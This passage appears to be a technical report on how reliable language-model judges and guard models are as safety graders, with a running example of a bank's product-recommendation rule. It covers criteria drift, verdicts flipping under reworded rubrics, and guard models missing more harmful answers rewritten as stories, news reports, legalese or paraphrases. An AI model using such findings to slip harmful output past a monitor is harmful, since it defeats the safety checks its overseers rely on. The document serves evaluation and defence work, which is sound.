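The bank could settle the £5,000 question by amending the rubric, but people often discover that a rule needs amending only when they read an output that exposes the gap. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners do this with EvalGen, a prototype tool for building graders. The participants, who included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, had all built products on language models.

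EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria and to write several candidate checks for each one, as either code or a prompt for a model judge. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the candidates that best match those marks. In the study, each participant had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known names from tweets and described them.

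The participants' criteria changed as they graded. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the names were. One participant marked an output as bad, despite thinking it wasn't, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

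The two kinds of drift have different consequences for a safety rule. Adding a prohibition after an unexpected failure improves the policy, but relaxing one because the application keeps breaking it may leave customers exposed to the harm the rule was meant to prevent. For example, after reading 30 answers that nudge customers toward the Growth Fund, the bank's reviewers may start to regard the nudge as normal. A reviewer shouldn't relax the rule partway through grading without approval from someone responsible for the policy.

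The study was small, and its participants had no existing policy to apply. A bank with a written rule and a regulator would probably see less drift. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the drift, because the criteria changed in response to the particular outputs. A new version of the assistant will produce new outputs, and some will probably raise questions the rubric doesn't answer.

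Drift also affects how the bank should measure its judge. Labels from before a change in the rule describe the old rule, so reviewers need to regrade those answers. And if the bank edits the rubric until the judge matches a set of labels, agreement on that set will be too high an estimate of agreement on other answers. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), which used GPT-4o to score the reasoning of AI agents, describes a better sequence. The researchers first went through 50 ambiguous cases by hand and adjusted the rubric until GPT-4o applied it as they intended. Three annotators then scored a sample of 300, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 92.3% of the time. That result is informative if the sample excluded the 50 cases used for tuning. Chrome for Developers likewise recommends a final test on 15 to 20 fresh outputs with expert labels, though a test that small could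 easily miss a serious weakness.

### How closely teams check their graders

The participants in the EvalGen study read few outputs carefully. Two of them graded between five and ten outputs each before choosing any criteria. Later, while the tool generated its checks, some participants graded for up to ten minutes and others stopped after ten outputs. One said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more outputs first.

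They then ran their checks on all 100 outputs and reviewed the results. Eight of the nine participants looked mainly at the outputs marked as failing, to see whether the failure was justified. This can reveal false alarms but not misses, because misses are bad outputs listed among the passes. Only one participant went through the table output by output.

Another experiment by Shankar and colleagues suggests how much such a habit could leave unnoticed. They graded every output of two other applications themselves and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades for each application.

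| Application | Outputs | Bad outputs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from doctor-patient calls | 84 | 27 | 67% | 10% |
| Writing product descriptions | 100 | 49 | 27% | 39% |

In the medical application, someone who read only the outputs that failed the checks would have read about 15 and missed the 18 bad ones that passed. The checks date from GPT-4 and included program code as well as model judges, so a current judge might miss fewer. Someone who read only the failures would still not see the bad outputs it passed.

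Participants varied in how much they trusted their graders. Shankar and colleagues asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the checks matched their own grades, and the answers ranged from 1 to 6 with a median of 4. Participants found model judges harder to trust than code, which they could read and edit more easily. But the researchers did not compare each participant's confidence with the error rate of their checks, so we can't tell from this study whether anyone relied on a judge more than its accuracy warranted.

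Newer research provides some evidence of the opposite mistake. *Evalet* (2025) found that practitioners who could not tell when to trust a model judge often dismissed its verdicts and went back to reading outputs themselves. The paper presents a tool that divides each output into fragments and shows the judge's assessment of each one, so that users can check the assessments separately. With the tool, participants used the judge more selectively. However, the judge identified around 90% of the relevant fragments, so here too the easiest check misses the judge's omissions, which a user can find only by reading the whole output.

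van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields that include healthcare, law and education. Their evaluation methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised procedures. Some had plenty of results but could not act on them, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model had caused a failure. van der Maden and colleagues also summarise a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. These figures suggest that many teams relied on their own reading more than on any automated grader. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and habits may have changed considerably since then. Interviews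 and surveys also record what people say they do, which is weak evidence about how many outputs they read before they accept a judge's verdicts.

There is at least one public case of overconfidence. Researchers posted a preprint claiming that GPT-4 could ace MIT's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Shankar and colleagues recount that critics debunked it within hours, partly because it had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. One preprint doesn't show how often companies make the same mistake before a launch. None of these studies measured over-reliance directly, which would require recording which verdicts a team accepts without reading the outputs, then comparing the team's confidence with the judge's error rate on those outputs.

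### Human agreement as the yardstick

When a model judge disagrees with a person, the judge may be right, because people make mistakes too. A compliance officer on her hundred-and-fiftieth answer, for example, will be tired. To test whether human error explains the disagreement, researchers can have several people label the same answers and compare the judge's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. In the studies by Varshney and colleagues and by Szymanski and colleagues, the judge agreed less with the people than they did with each other.

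It is misleading to compare how often a judge matches the majority verdict with how often two reviewers match each other. A majority of three filters out most individual slips, so it is easier to match than one colleague. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 of the bank's answers. They are unanimous on 84. On the other 16, Chloe is the odd one out ten times, Anna four times and Ben twice. The judge sides with the majority on all 16 but contradicts the whole panel on six of the 84. The judge seems better than the people because it matches the majority 94% of the time, while two reviewers match each other only 89% of the time on average.

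Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, make the comparison between a judge and human reviewers fair by leaving out one reviewer at a time. They then compare how well that reviewer and the judge each match the remaining reviewers.

| Person left out | Person's average agreement with the other two | Judge's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
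| Anna | 90% | 88% |
| Ben | 91% | 87% |
| Chloe | 87% | 91% |

The judge does better than Chloe but worse than Anna or Ben. To pass the test, it must beat at least half the reviewers, and here it beats at most one of the three. The full test also requires statistical evidence for each win, since differences this small on 100 answers could be due to chance, and it makes an allowance for the judge's lower cost.

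With numerical scores, the judge beats a reviewer on an item when its score is closer than the reviewer's to the average of the other two reviewers' scores. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied this version of the test to a judge of question answering. Its annotators were three graduate students in natural-language processing, who scored sets of 74 and 72 questions. Passing against students would justify replacing only students, so the bank's panel has to consist of the people the judge is supposed to replace.

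*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method for cases where the annotators did not all label the same items, and checks it against known correct answers. On 300 items, the average person was right 94% of the time. Of 45 combinations of judge and prompting technique, 36 were less accurate than that, and all 36 failed the test. Eight of the other nine passed. These results support the test. They also weaken the objection, because most of the combinations made more mistakes than the average person did.

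A judge's pass means little if the reviewers hardly agree with each other. If Anna, Ben and Chloe label almost at random, a poor judge can match them as well as they match each other. *AltRA-Test* warns against using its test when human agreement is very low. Forced choices are also a problem, because a judge can win by breaking ties the way the reviewers do.

This comparison can also mislead when violations of a safety rule are rare. If Anna, Ben and Chloe each flag ten of the 100 answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with each of them 90% of the time. It would do as well as Anna and better than Chloe without detecting any violations. The bank can avoid this by repeating the comparison on violations alone, taking the answers that two reviewers both flagged and counting how many of them the third reviewer flagged and how many the judge flagged. With only a handful of such answers,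 the result will be imprecise, but it does compare the judge's misses with a person's.

A team can also measure a reviewer's tiredness by having them label some outputs twice. If a team has only one expert, Chrome for Developers suggests that the expert relabel a random 10% of the outputs a week later without seeing the earlier labels. If the two sets differ, the reviewer was careless or the rule is unclear, and either way the labels are an unreliable standard for the judge. The same guide suggests saving time by having a model write the first labels for experts to correct. This is risky when the labels will be used to test a judge, because a tired reviewer may accept the model's verdict on a doubtful answer, and some of the measured agreement would then be the model's agreement with itself.

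In simulations from the early version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues gave reviewers a random error rate of 30% and found that this usually affected which judge came out best less than tie-breaking habits did. Every judge is scored against the same human labels, so errors in those labels tend to lower all the judges' scores together. However, the errors significantly affected estimates of how common a property was. Tired reviewers may therefore still help the bank choose the better of two judges but mislead it about how often its assistant breaks the rule.

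## Experiments that reword the rule without changing its meaning

A deployer can test whether a judge is consistent without human labels, although it needs them to learn whether the judge is right. If the bank rewords its rule without changing its meaning and the judge changes its verdict on an answer, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answer is a close call like the Easy Saver recommendation. Another member of the compliance team would have worded the rule differently, and the pass rate should not depend on who wrote it.

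### Separating the effect of wording from noise

Weng and colleagues ran the most careful test of this. They gave each judge a record of what an AI agent had done, together with a policy of six short rules, and asked whether the agent's behaviour was safe or unsafe. They then rewrote the policy, left the record unchanged and counted how often the verdict flipped. They used three kinds of rewrite that preserve a rule's meaning. These might look as follows when applied to the bank's rule.

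| Version | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Original | The assistant must not recommend a particular product, unless it is one of the bank's own savings accounts and the customer asked about savings accounts. |
| New syntax | Recommending a particular product is something the assistant must not do, unless it is one of the bank's own savings accounts and the customer asked about savings accounts. |
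| New vocabulary | The assistant is prohibited from recommending a specific product, unless it is one of the bank's own savings accounts and the customer enquired about savings accounts. |
| Exception moved to the front | If the customer asked about savings accounts, recommending one of the bank's own is acceptable. Recommending a product in any other case is a violation. |

A language model wrote the rewrites, and three annotators compared each one with the original on six points: the strength of the prohibition, the behaviour it covers, the exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict when the facts are unclear, and how serious an act must be to count as a violation. A rewrite qualified only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites qualified, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they also qualified.

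The annotators may have been too lenient in deciding that the rewordings kept the rule's meaning. In the paper's example of new vocabulary, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". A lawyer would distinguish each term from its replacement, and a language-model judge that did the same would not necessarily be wrong.

A judge's verdict can also change between runs of the same prompt, which is called rerun noise. Part of this noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. Weng and colleagues ran every original prompt three times at temperature zero and measured how often two of the runs disagreed.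 They subtracted this rate from the flip rate under each rewrite and attributed the remainder, the excess flip rate, to wording. For example, if rewriting flips 9% of verdicts and rerunning flips 7%, the excess flip rate is 2%.

This noise can be spread unevenly across questions, which an average doesn't show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini repeatedly chose between two answers to each of twelve questions. Its flip rate was zero on three questions and above 40% on three others. Rerun noise of 6% on the bank's test could likewise mean that the judge is consistent on most answers and nearly random on a few.

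### How many verdicts the rewording flipped

Weng and colleagues tested four small, cheap models of the kind companies often use for automated grading, and then GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model from OpenAI. The figures below are excess flip rates, except those for rerun noise.

| Judge | Rerun noise | New syntax | New vocabulary | Exceptions moved | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
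| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

The pooled excess is statistically significant for three of the small models but not for GPT-5.4-mini. On the bank's 200 answers, an excess of 3.6% would be about seven verdicts, and 7.6% would be about fifteen. Litmus's default threshold allows ten failures, so the rule's wording alone could determine whether the assistant passes, although flips in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

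Moving exceptions reduced the reliability of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than any other rewrite did, and one published case suggests why. Under the original policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged in all three runs that it was safe for an agent to republish material from a public-health website. The policy prohibited sharing private information without verified authorization, but the text was public, so this rule did not apply. When the rewrite put the authorization first, the verdict changed to "unsafe" because the agent had not verified its right to reuse the text. The judge seems to have treated authorization as a condition for sharing anything. The bank's judge could make the same mistake by flagging a general explanation of bonds because the customer had not asked about savings accounts.

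The excess rates for the noisier judges may be too low, because Weng and colleagues take the majority verdict of the three reruns as the original verdict. If two runs return "safe" and one returns "unsafe", two of the three possible pairs disagree, but only one of the three runs differs from the majority. A judge that ignored the rewording would therefore tend to flip less often than its measured rerun noise, and subtracting that noise would push its excess below zero. A separate test in the same paper fits this explanation. In that test, rewriting the policy multiplied GPT-5.4-mini's odds of a flip by about 2.4, a highly significant effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is thus good evidence that rewording has little effect on it, but the true effect could still be a few percentage points.

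Gemini 3 Flash also often failed to return a readable verdict, which affected 153 of the 735 comparisons between original and rewritten policies. The 7.6% excess leaves these comparisons out, and counting each as a flip would raise it to 26.6%. A deployer needs a rule for unreadable verdicts before the test begins, because software that records them as passes would inflate the pass rate.

Adding text unrelated to the rule can also change a judge's verdict. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers, review dates and evaluator IDs to the policy, the share of verdicts that flipped among the small models ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures include verdicts that would have changed on a rerun anyway, which could account for most of the flips by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. But such noise should flip verdicts about equally in both directions, and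 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", so an official-looking header apparently makes a judge somewhat stricter. Compliance departments routinely add such headers, so the bank should strip them from the rubric, or at least keep them the same from one test to the next.

### Whether the results carry over to another policy

Half of the records that Weng and colleagues took from ASSEBench, their main benchmark, are ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the whole collection. They chose this mix so that they could compare ambiguous records with clear ones. For the judges that graded smaller samples, a third or a quarter of the records were ambiguous. The choice of sample hardly affects the excess flip rates, although a small change in wording would be expected to matter most in a close case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess flip rate of 3.3% on clear records and 4.0% on ambiguous ones,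 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 3.7% and 3.3%. With the natural mix, Claude Haiku's rate on this benchmark would be about 3.4% instead of 3.6%.

The choice of policy affects them much more. Weng and colleagues wrote a second policy based on ASSEBench's own risk categories, certified new rewrites the same way and tested the four small models on 150 records.

| Judge | Excess flips, first policy | Excess flips, second policy |
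|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four to the most sensitive. The figures also changed over time. When Weng and colleagues repeated the original test later, Gemini 3 Flash's excess had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2%, and its rerun noise had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. They suspect that providers had updated the models. So the bank can't choose a judge from a published table, even a recent one, but it can run the same test on its own rule, which takes little work. Three reruns and three rewrites for each of 200 answers come to 1,200 calls, and because the bank has one rubric, its staff would have to check only three rewrites for equivalence.

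Both policies were short, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover policies with hundreds of clauses, legal terminology and special exemptions. The effect may well be larger for those policies because they contain more exceptions to misplace, but nobody has measured it with certified rewrites.

### Changing a strict policy into a lenient one

A judge that ignored the policy would give the same verdicts however the policy was worded. To rule this out, Weng and colleagues also changed the policy in a way that should alter the verdicts. They wrote a strict and a lenient version covering the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict version used phrases like "must not" and "any", and included an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", with an instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases.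 Under the strict version, for example, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it was unsafe if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if the disclosure caused significant harm.

Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 71% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the verdicts, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 59%. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. This is strong evidence that the judges use the policy they are given.

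Weng and colleagues' figures indicate that the judges they tested respond mostly to a policy's content and partly to its form. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, where the contrast is smallest, switching to the lenient policy flipped more than three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did beyond noise. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". However, a deployer who sees a single verdict can't tell whether the policy's content or its form produced it.

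Nearly all the flips went in the right direction, but that doesn't show that the judges responded by the right amount. Switching policies flipped between 30% and 68% of the small models' verdicts on clear records, where people who labelled strictly and people who labelled leniently had agreed. The two policies may be further apart than the ASSEBench standards those people followed, but the judges may also have overreacted to phrases like "when in doubt". If the bank added "when in doubt, mark it as a violation" to its rubric, the judge would probably flag more answers, and only human labels could show whether it had flagged the right ones. The lenient policy still covers the same six kinds of behaviour, so this test doesn't show what happens when a rule conflicts with the view of safety that a judge learned in training.

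### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C)

E is the pooled excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. C is the share of the judge's flips, across all rewritten policies, that occur on clear records under an equivalent rewrite. If the result is negative, the score is 0.

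GPT-5.6 Sol has E = 0, D = 1 and C = 0.31, so its score is

1 − 5 × (0 + 0 + 0.3 × 0.31) = 1 − 0.465 ≈ 0.54

Weng and colleagues label this "Fragile". GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 ("Moderate"), Claude Haiku 4.5 0.47, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.28, and Gemini 3 Flash between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below GPT-5.4-mini despite having fewer excess flips, and its whole deduction comes from C.

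C is a poor basis for this deduction because it measures where flips occur, not how many there are. A judge that flipped only once in the whole test, on a clear record, would have C = 1 and a score of 0. A judge with 100 flips, ten of them on clear records under equivalent rewrites, would have C = 0.1 and a deduction of only 0.15.

C also depends on the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol's test had the same design as those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in which 100 of the 150 ASSEBench records were clear. Weng and colleagues used five kinds of rewrite in this part of the study, three of which preserved the policy's meaning. If a judge's flips were pure noise, scattered evenly over all the records and rewrites, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would fall on clear records under equivalent rewrites. GPT-5.6 Sol's C is lower, at 31%, and its flips do not exceed its rerun noise, so the 31% is not evidence that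 wording affected the judge.

By the same calculation, a purely noisy judge would score 0.40 on GPT-5.6 Sol's sample, 0.55 on GPT-5.4-mini's sample, where half the records were ambiguous, and 0.19 on a sample with the natural share of clear records (90%). Part of the gap between the two OpenAI models may therefore come from differences in the records they graded.

For a judge with almost no rerun noise, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, flips on clear records do point to a problem with wording. The excess flip rate on clear records measures that problem directly, without depending on the mix of records. If noise causes the flips, they are still bad, but the bank should rerun the judge rather than rewrite the rubric.

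Weng and colleagues also used their judgement to set the score's weights and scale. They say the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would score near zero. Labels like "Fragile" therefore have no fixed meaning outside this set of judges.

Their Judge Card is more useful to a deployer. It is a standard form that lists the components of the score separately, along with the judge's exact version, the test date, the policy, the temperature, the required output format, and the number of reruns and unreadable verdicts. If the bank's pass rate drops between two launches, this record helps show whether the assistant got worse or the provider changed the judge.

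### Effects of question wording, score scales and rule order

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on a larger scale but outside safety. The researchers had five models grade conversations, summaries and answers to questions, with five wordings of each grading prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 when the models regraded the same items with the same prompt at almost zero temperature, but it averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people who graded with the same varied wordings reached 0.80.

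This effect looks far larger than the one in Weng and colleagues' study, but the paraphrases were looser. In one pair of prompts, the first used the word "understandable" and the second used "clear and easy to comprehend", and a dense paragraph could satisfy the first without satisfying the second. Many of the tasks also used scales of five or ten points, on which a judge's scores can differ by a single point. On yes-or-no questions, the verdict under the original wording matched the majority verdict across the five wordings 94.7% of the time. About one verdict in nineteen therefore depended on the wording, which is close to the raw flip rates under Weng and colleagues' rewrites.

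Subasic and colleagues also found that repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39. A deployer who runs the judge at a similar temperature may therefore see its grades change as much from rerunning the test as from rewording the rubric.

A judge's scores can also depend on how the scale is numbered and ordered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale while leaving the descriptions attached to the same levels of quality, so that a judge following the descriptions would give equivalent scores. The change affected every judge in the study to some degree. A judge used to high numbers meaning good answers might grade differently on a scale where they mean bad ones, like the one Varshney and colleagues used, where 5 meant an explicit violation. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found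 that models favour score options at particular positions in the list. Shuffling the list a few times reduced the error for most models, though agreement with people improved mainly for the models with a strong bias.

Slight evidence favors a short scale if a deployer has to use one. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, compared scales of five to ten points and found that judges agreed most on the five-point scale. The comparison used only 30 samples and three judges, and it did not include scales shorter than five points. A yes-or-no verdict avoids the numbering problem and most of the ordering problem.

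The order of the rules can also matter, as it did for DynaGuard-8B when Li and colleagues shuffled them. Larger models seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that weaker models were more sensitive to the prompt, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's result. However, it compared a prompt that allowed equivalent wording with one that required the rubric to be met explicitly and completely, and a good judge should grade differently under the two.

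*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple predictor guessed the judge's verdict better than chance from the text of a criterion alone, without seeing the answer. This could happen even if the judge graded accurately, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, anyone could guess that most of the bank's answers comply with "do not insult the customer" without reading them. The paper claims only an association, not causation.

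### Repeated runs and votes

The simplest way to reduce variation between reruns is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run did on average. For two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it beat even the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero requires only one run, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and in the same experiments this setting lowered accuracy.

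When a judge gives numeric scores, a deployer can average them across runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight scores, because a single score is one random draw from those the judge might give. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found diminishing returns from adding runs to a majority vote, with modest gains on research reports and larger ones on coding tasks.

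A majority vote also makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more frequent. If the judge flags a certain fund recommendation in 70% of runs, a single run misses it 30% of the time and the majority of three misses it 22% of the time. But if the judge flags the recommendation in 30% of runs, voting raises the miss rate from 70% to 78%. For a zero-tolerance rule, the bank could instead count an answer as a violation if any of the three runs flags it. This would reduce the miss rate in the second case to 34% but cause more false alarms.

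Voting over several wordings of the rubric should reduce both the variation between reruns and the effect of an unlucky phrase. Subasic and colleagues recommend it, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The table gives the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores on their three datasets with public human ratings.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
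| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score from five wordings | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score from five wordings | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Only items on which more than half the wordings agree | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The last method scores best partly because it leaves out the items on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hard ones. The bank can't leave hard answers out of a safety test. Taking the most common score, which is closest to an ordinary vote, did no better overall than the original wording alone. Averaging helped on all three datasets, but Subasic and colleagues did not compare it with averaging five runs of one wording, and they acknowledge that repetition may explain part of the gain. They see little benefit in voting over wordings for yes-or-no verdicts.

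The bank could still benefit from a second and third wording by having a reviewer read every answer on which the judge's verdict changes with the wording. Participants in the EvalGen study rarely opened outputs that had passed, and a changed verdict gives a reviewer a reason to open some of them. This won't find violations that the judge misses under every wording.

A vote among different models might find some of those. Weng and colleagues found that their four small models mostly flipped on different records. They also proved that if three models flip independently, their majority vote flips at a rate of at most about three times the square of their average flip rate, or 0.75% when the average is 5%. But low overlap doesn't establish independence, and if most of the models misread "recommend" in the same way, they will outvote one that reads it correctly.

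### Yes-or-no checks and locked rubrics

Repetition leaves the exception in the judge's prompt, where its position can still mislead. The bank could remove it by splitting the rule into separate questions:

- Does the answer recommend, rank or steer the customer toward a particular product?
- Is every such product one of the bank's own savings accounts?
- Did the customer ask about savings accounts?

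Ordinary program code then combines the replies. The verdict is a violation if the first reply is yes and either of the others is no. The questions don't present the exception as an exception, so moving it within the rule cannot change the verdict. The questions can still be badly worded, and a wrong reply to any one of them can produce a wrong verdict.

It is uncertain whether such splitting improves accuracy. Hong, Yao and colleagues (*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, 2026) compared asking for a score directly with CheckEval, a method that turns criteria into checklist questions, using four models and four collections of essays, summaries and other texts. The checklist agreed with human scores better in nine of the 16 combinations of model and collection and worse in seven, including all four models on one set of student essays. The method should suit a prohibition with a clear exception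 better than it suits essay quality, which is not simply a sum of yes-or-no facts, but this experiment did not test such a prohibition.

Hong and colleagues propose a stricter version called RULERS. A language model converts the rubric into a fixed specification with a checklist, descriptions of each score and rules about what counts as evidence. Software stores it with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and the judge uses the same specification for every text. The judge must also cite passages to support its decisions, and software checks those passages against the text where possible. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples adjusts the results to the human scale.

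With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS, which locks the specification, stayed relatively stable when Hong and colleagues paraphrased the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Methods that used the raw rubric tended to shift more. The lock may not be the main reason for this difference. When they removed only the lock, agreement with human scores fell on all four collections, from 0.71 to 0.68 on one and from 0.61 to 0.55 on another, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain any one of these drops. They also found that adjusting scores to the human scale seems to make methods without a lock less sensitive to wording.

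A bank that pastes the same rubric into every prompt has already locked the wording in the simplest way, since all 200 answers are graded against identical text. A stored specification helps when the bank tests the next version of its assistant, because nobody can have changed the rubric unnoticed between tests. But any vagueness in the original rule carries over into the specification, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and the language model that writes it may produce a different one on another attempt. The bank should therefore try several equivalent wordings on answers that its reviewers have already labelled, and compare the wordings' miss rates before locking one.

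## Experiments that change the output being graded

Even with a locked rubric, a judge that graded the bank's old assistant well may grade the next version badly because the new answers read differently. Suppose the bank tells its assistant to sound warmer, and "Our Growth Fund suits long-term savers" becomes "Lots of people saving for a first home have been really happy with our Growth Fund." Both sentences steer the customer toward a product. If the judge flags only the first, the pass rate will rise even though customers receive as many fund recommendations as before. Researchers test for this by keeping the rule fixed and changing the style, layout or source of the answers.

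### The same content as a list, a news report or a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers to harmful requests from a public dataset. Half of the answers had been labelled harmful by a majority of three annotators. A language model rewrote each answer in three styles, as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and the keywords. A person who had not seen the original labels labelled the rewrites and matched the originals at least 99% of the time in each style.

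Four open guard models from 2024 graded every version. The table gives their miss rates. The last two columns are calculated from their error rates and show how many of the 100 answers each judge passed, when the correct number is always about 50.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, list | Misses, news | Misses, story | Passed, original | Passed, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 45 | 61 |
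| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 70 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 42 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 45 | 53 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled on stories, but its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also raised fewer false alarms. Each group contains only 50 harmful answers. WildGuard missed five more on stories, which could be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed twelve more and ShieldGemma ten more, and those increases are less likely to be chance. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter on stories, so a deployer can't predict from the style whether a judge will become stricter or more lenient.

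Rewriting the outputs as stories may also have changed their content slightly. In one published example, a plain list of techniques becomes a florid tale about sinister forces, and a judge that considers how usable the instructions are might reasonably grade it more leniently. A bank's assistant is unlikely to tell stories. The formal news tone is closer to how a bank writes, and it doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate but barely affected the other three judges. These results concern accidental changes of style, whereas text written deliberately to mislead a judge can defeat some judges entirely.

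Ordinary paraphrases can also change verdicts. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased answers and ran them through six guard models of the same generation. They counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer received a different verdict from the original. This happened for less than 1% of the answers that a judge had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the judge. The higher figures call for caution because they seem to be based on few answers (some are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%) and because a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

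Pinneri and Louizos then tried more distinctive styles, including legalese and pirate talk. The share of confidently safe answers whose verdict changed rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 0.06% to 18.9% for IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian 8B. A bank's lawyers may well add legalese to its application's answers. Most of those answers should be compliant, so even a modest increase in false alarms would affect the pass rate.

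They also trained the judges to give the same score to every paraphrase of an answer. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts on ordinary paraphrases by 45% to 81%. But on the distinctive styles, the rate of changed verdicts for confidently safe answers rose to 10% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 27% for Granite Guardian 8B. Training on paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will grade consistently when an answer is written in a tone it wasn't trained on.

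### Newer judges

More recent judges do better, at least on an easier test. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added a fixed passage before or after 600 otherwise unchanged chatbot replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. Passages that altered only the tone, such as disclaimers, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of those of Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard model. They flipped at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges, which included Claude Haiku 4.5. No added passage of any kind flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% that changed when the judge was rerun.

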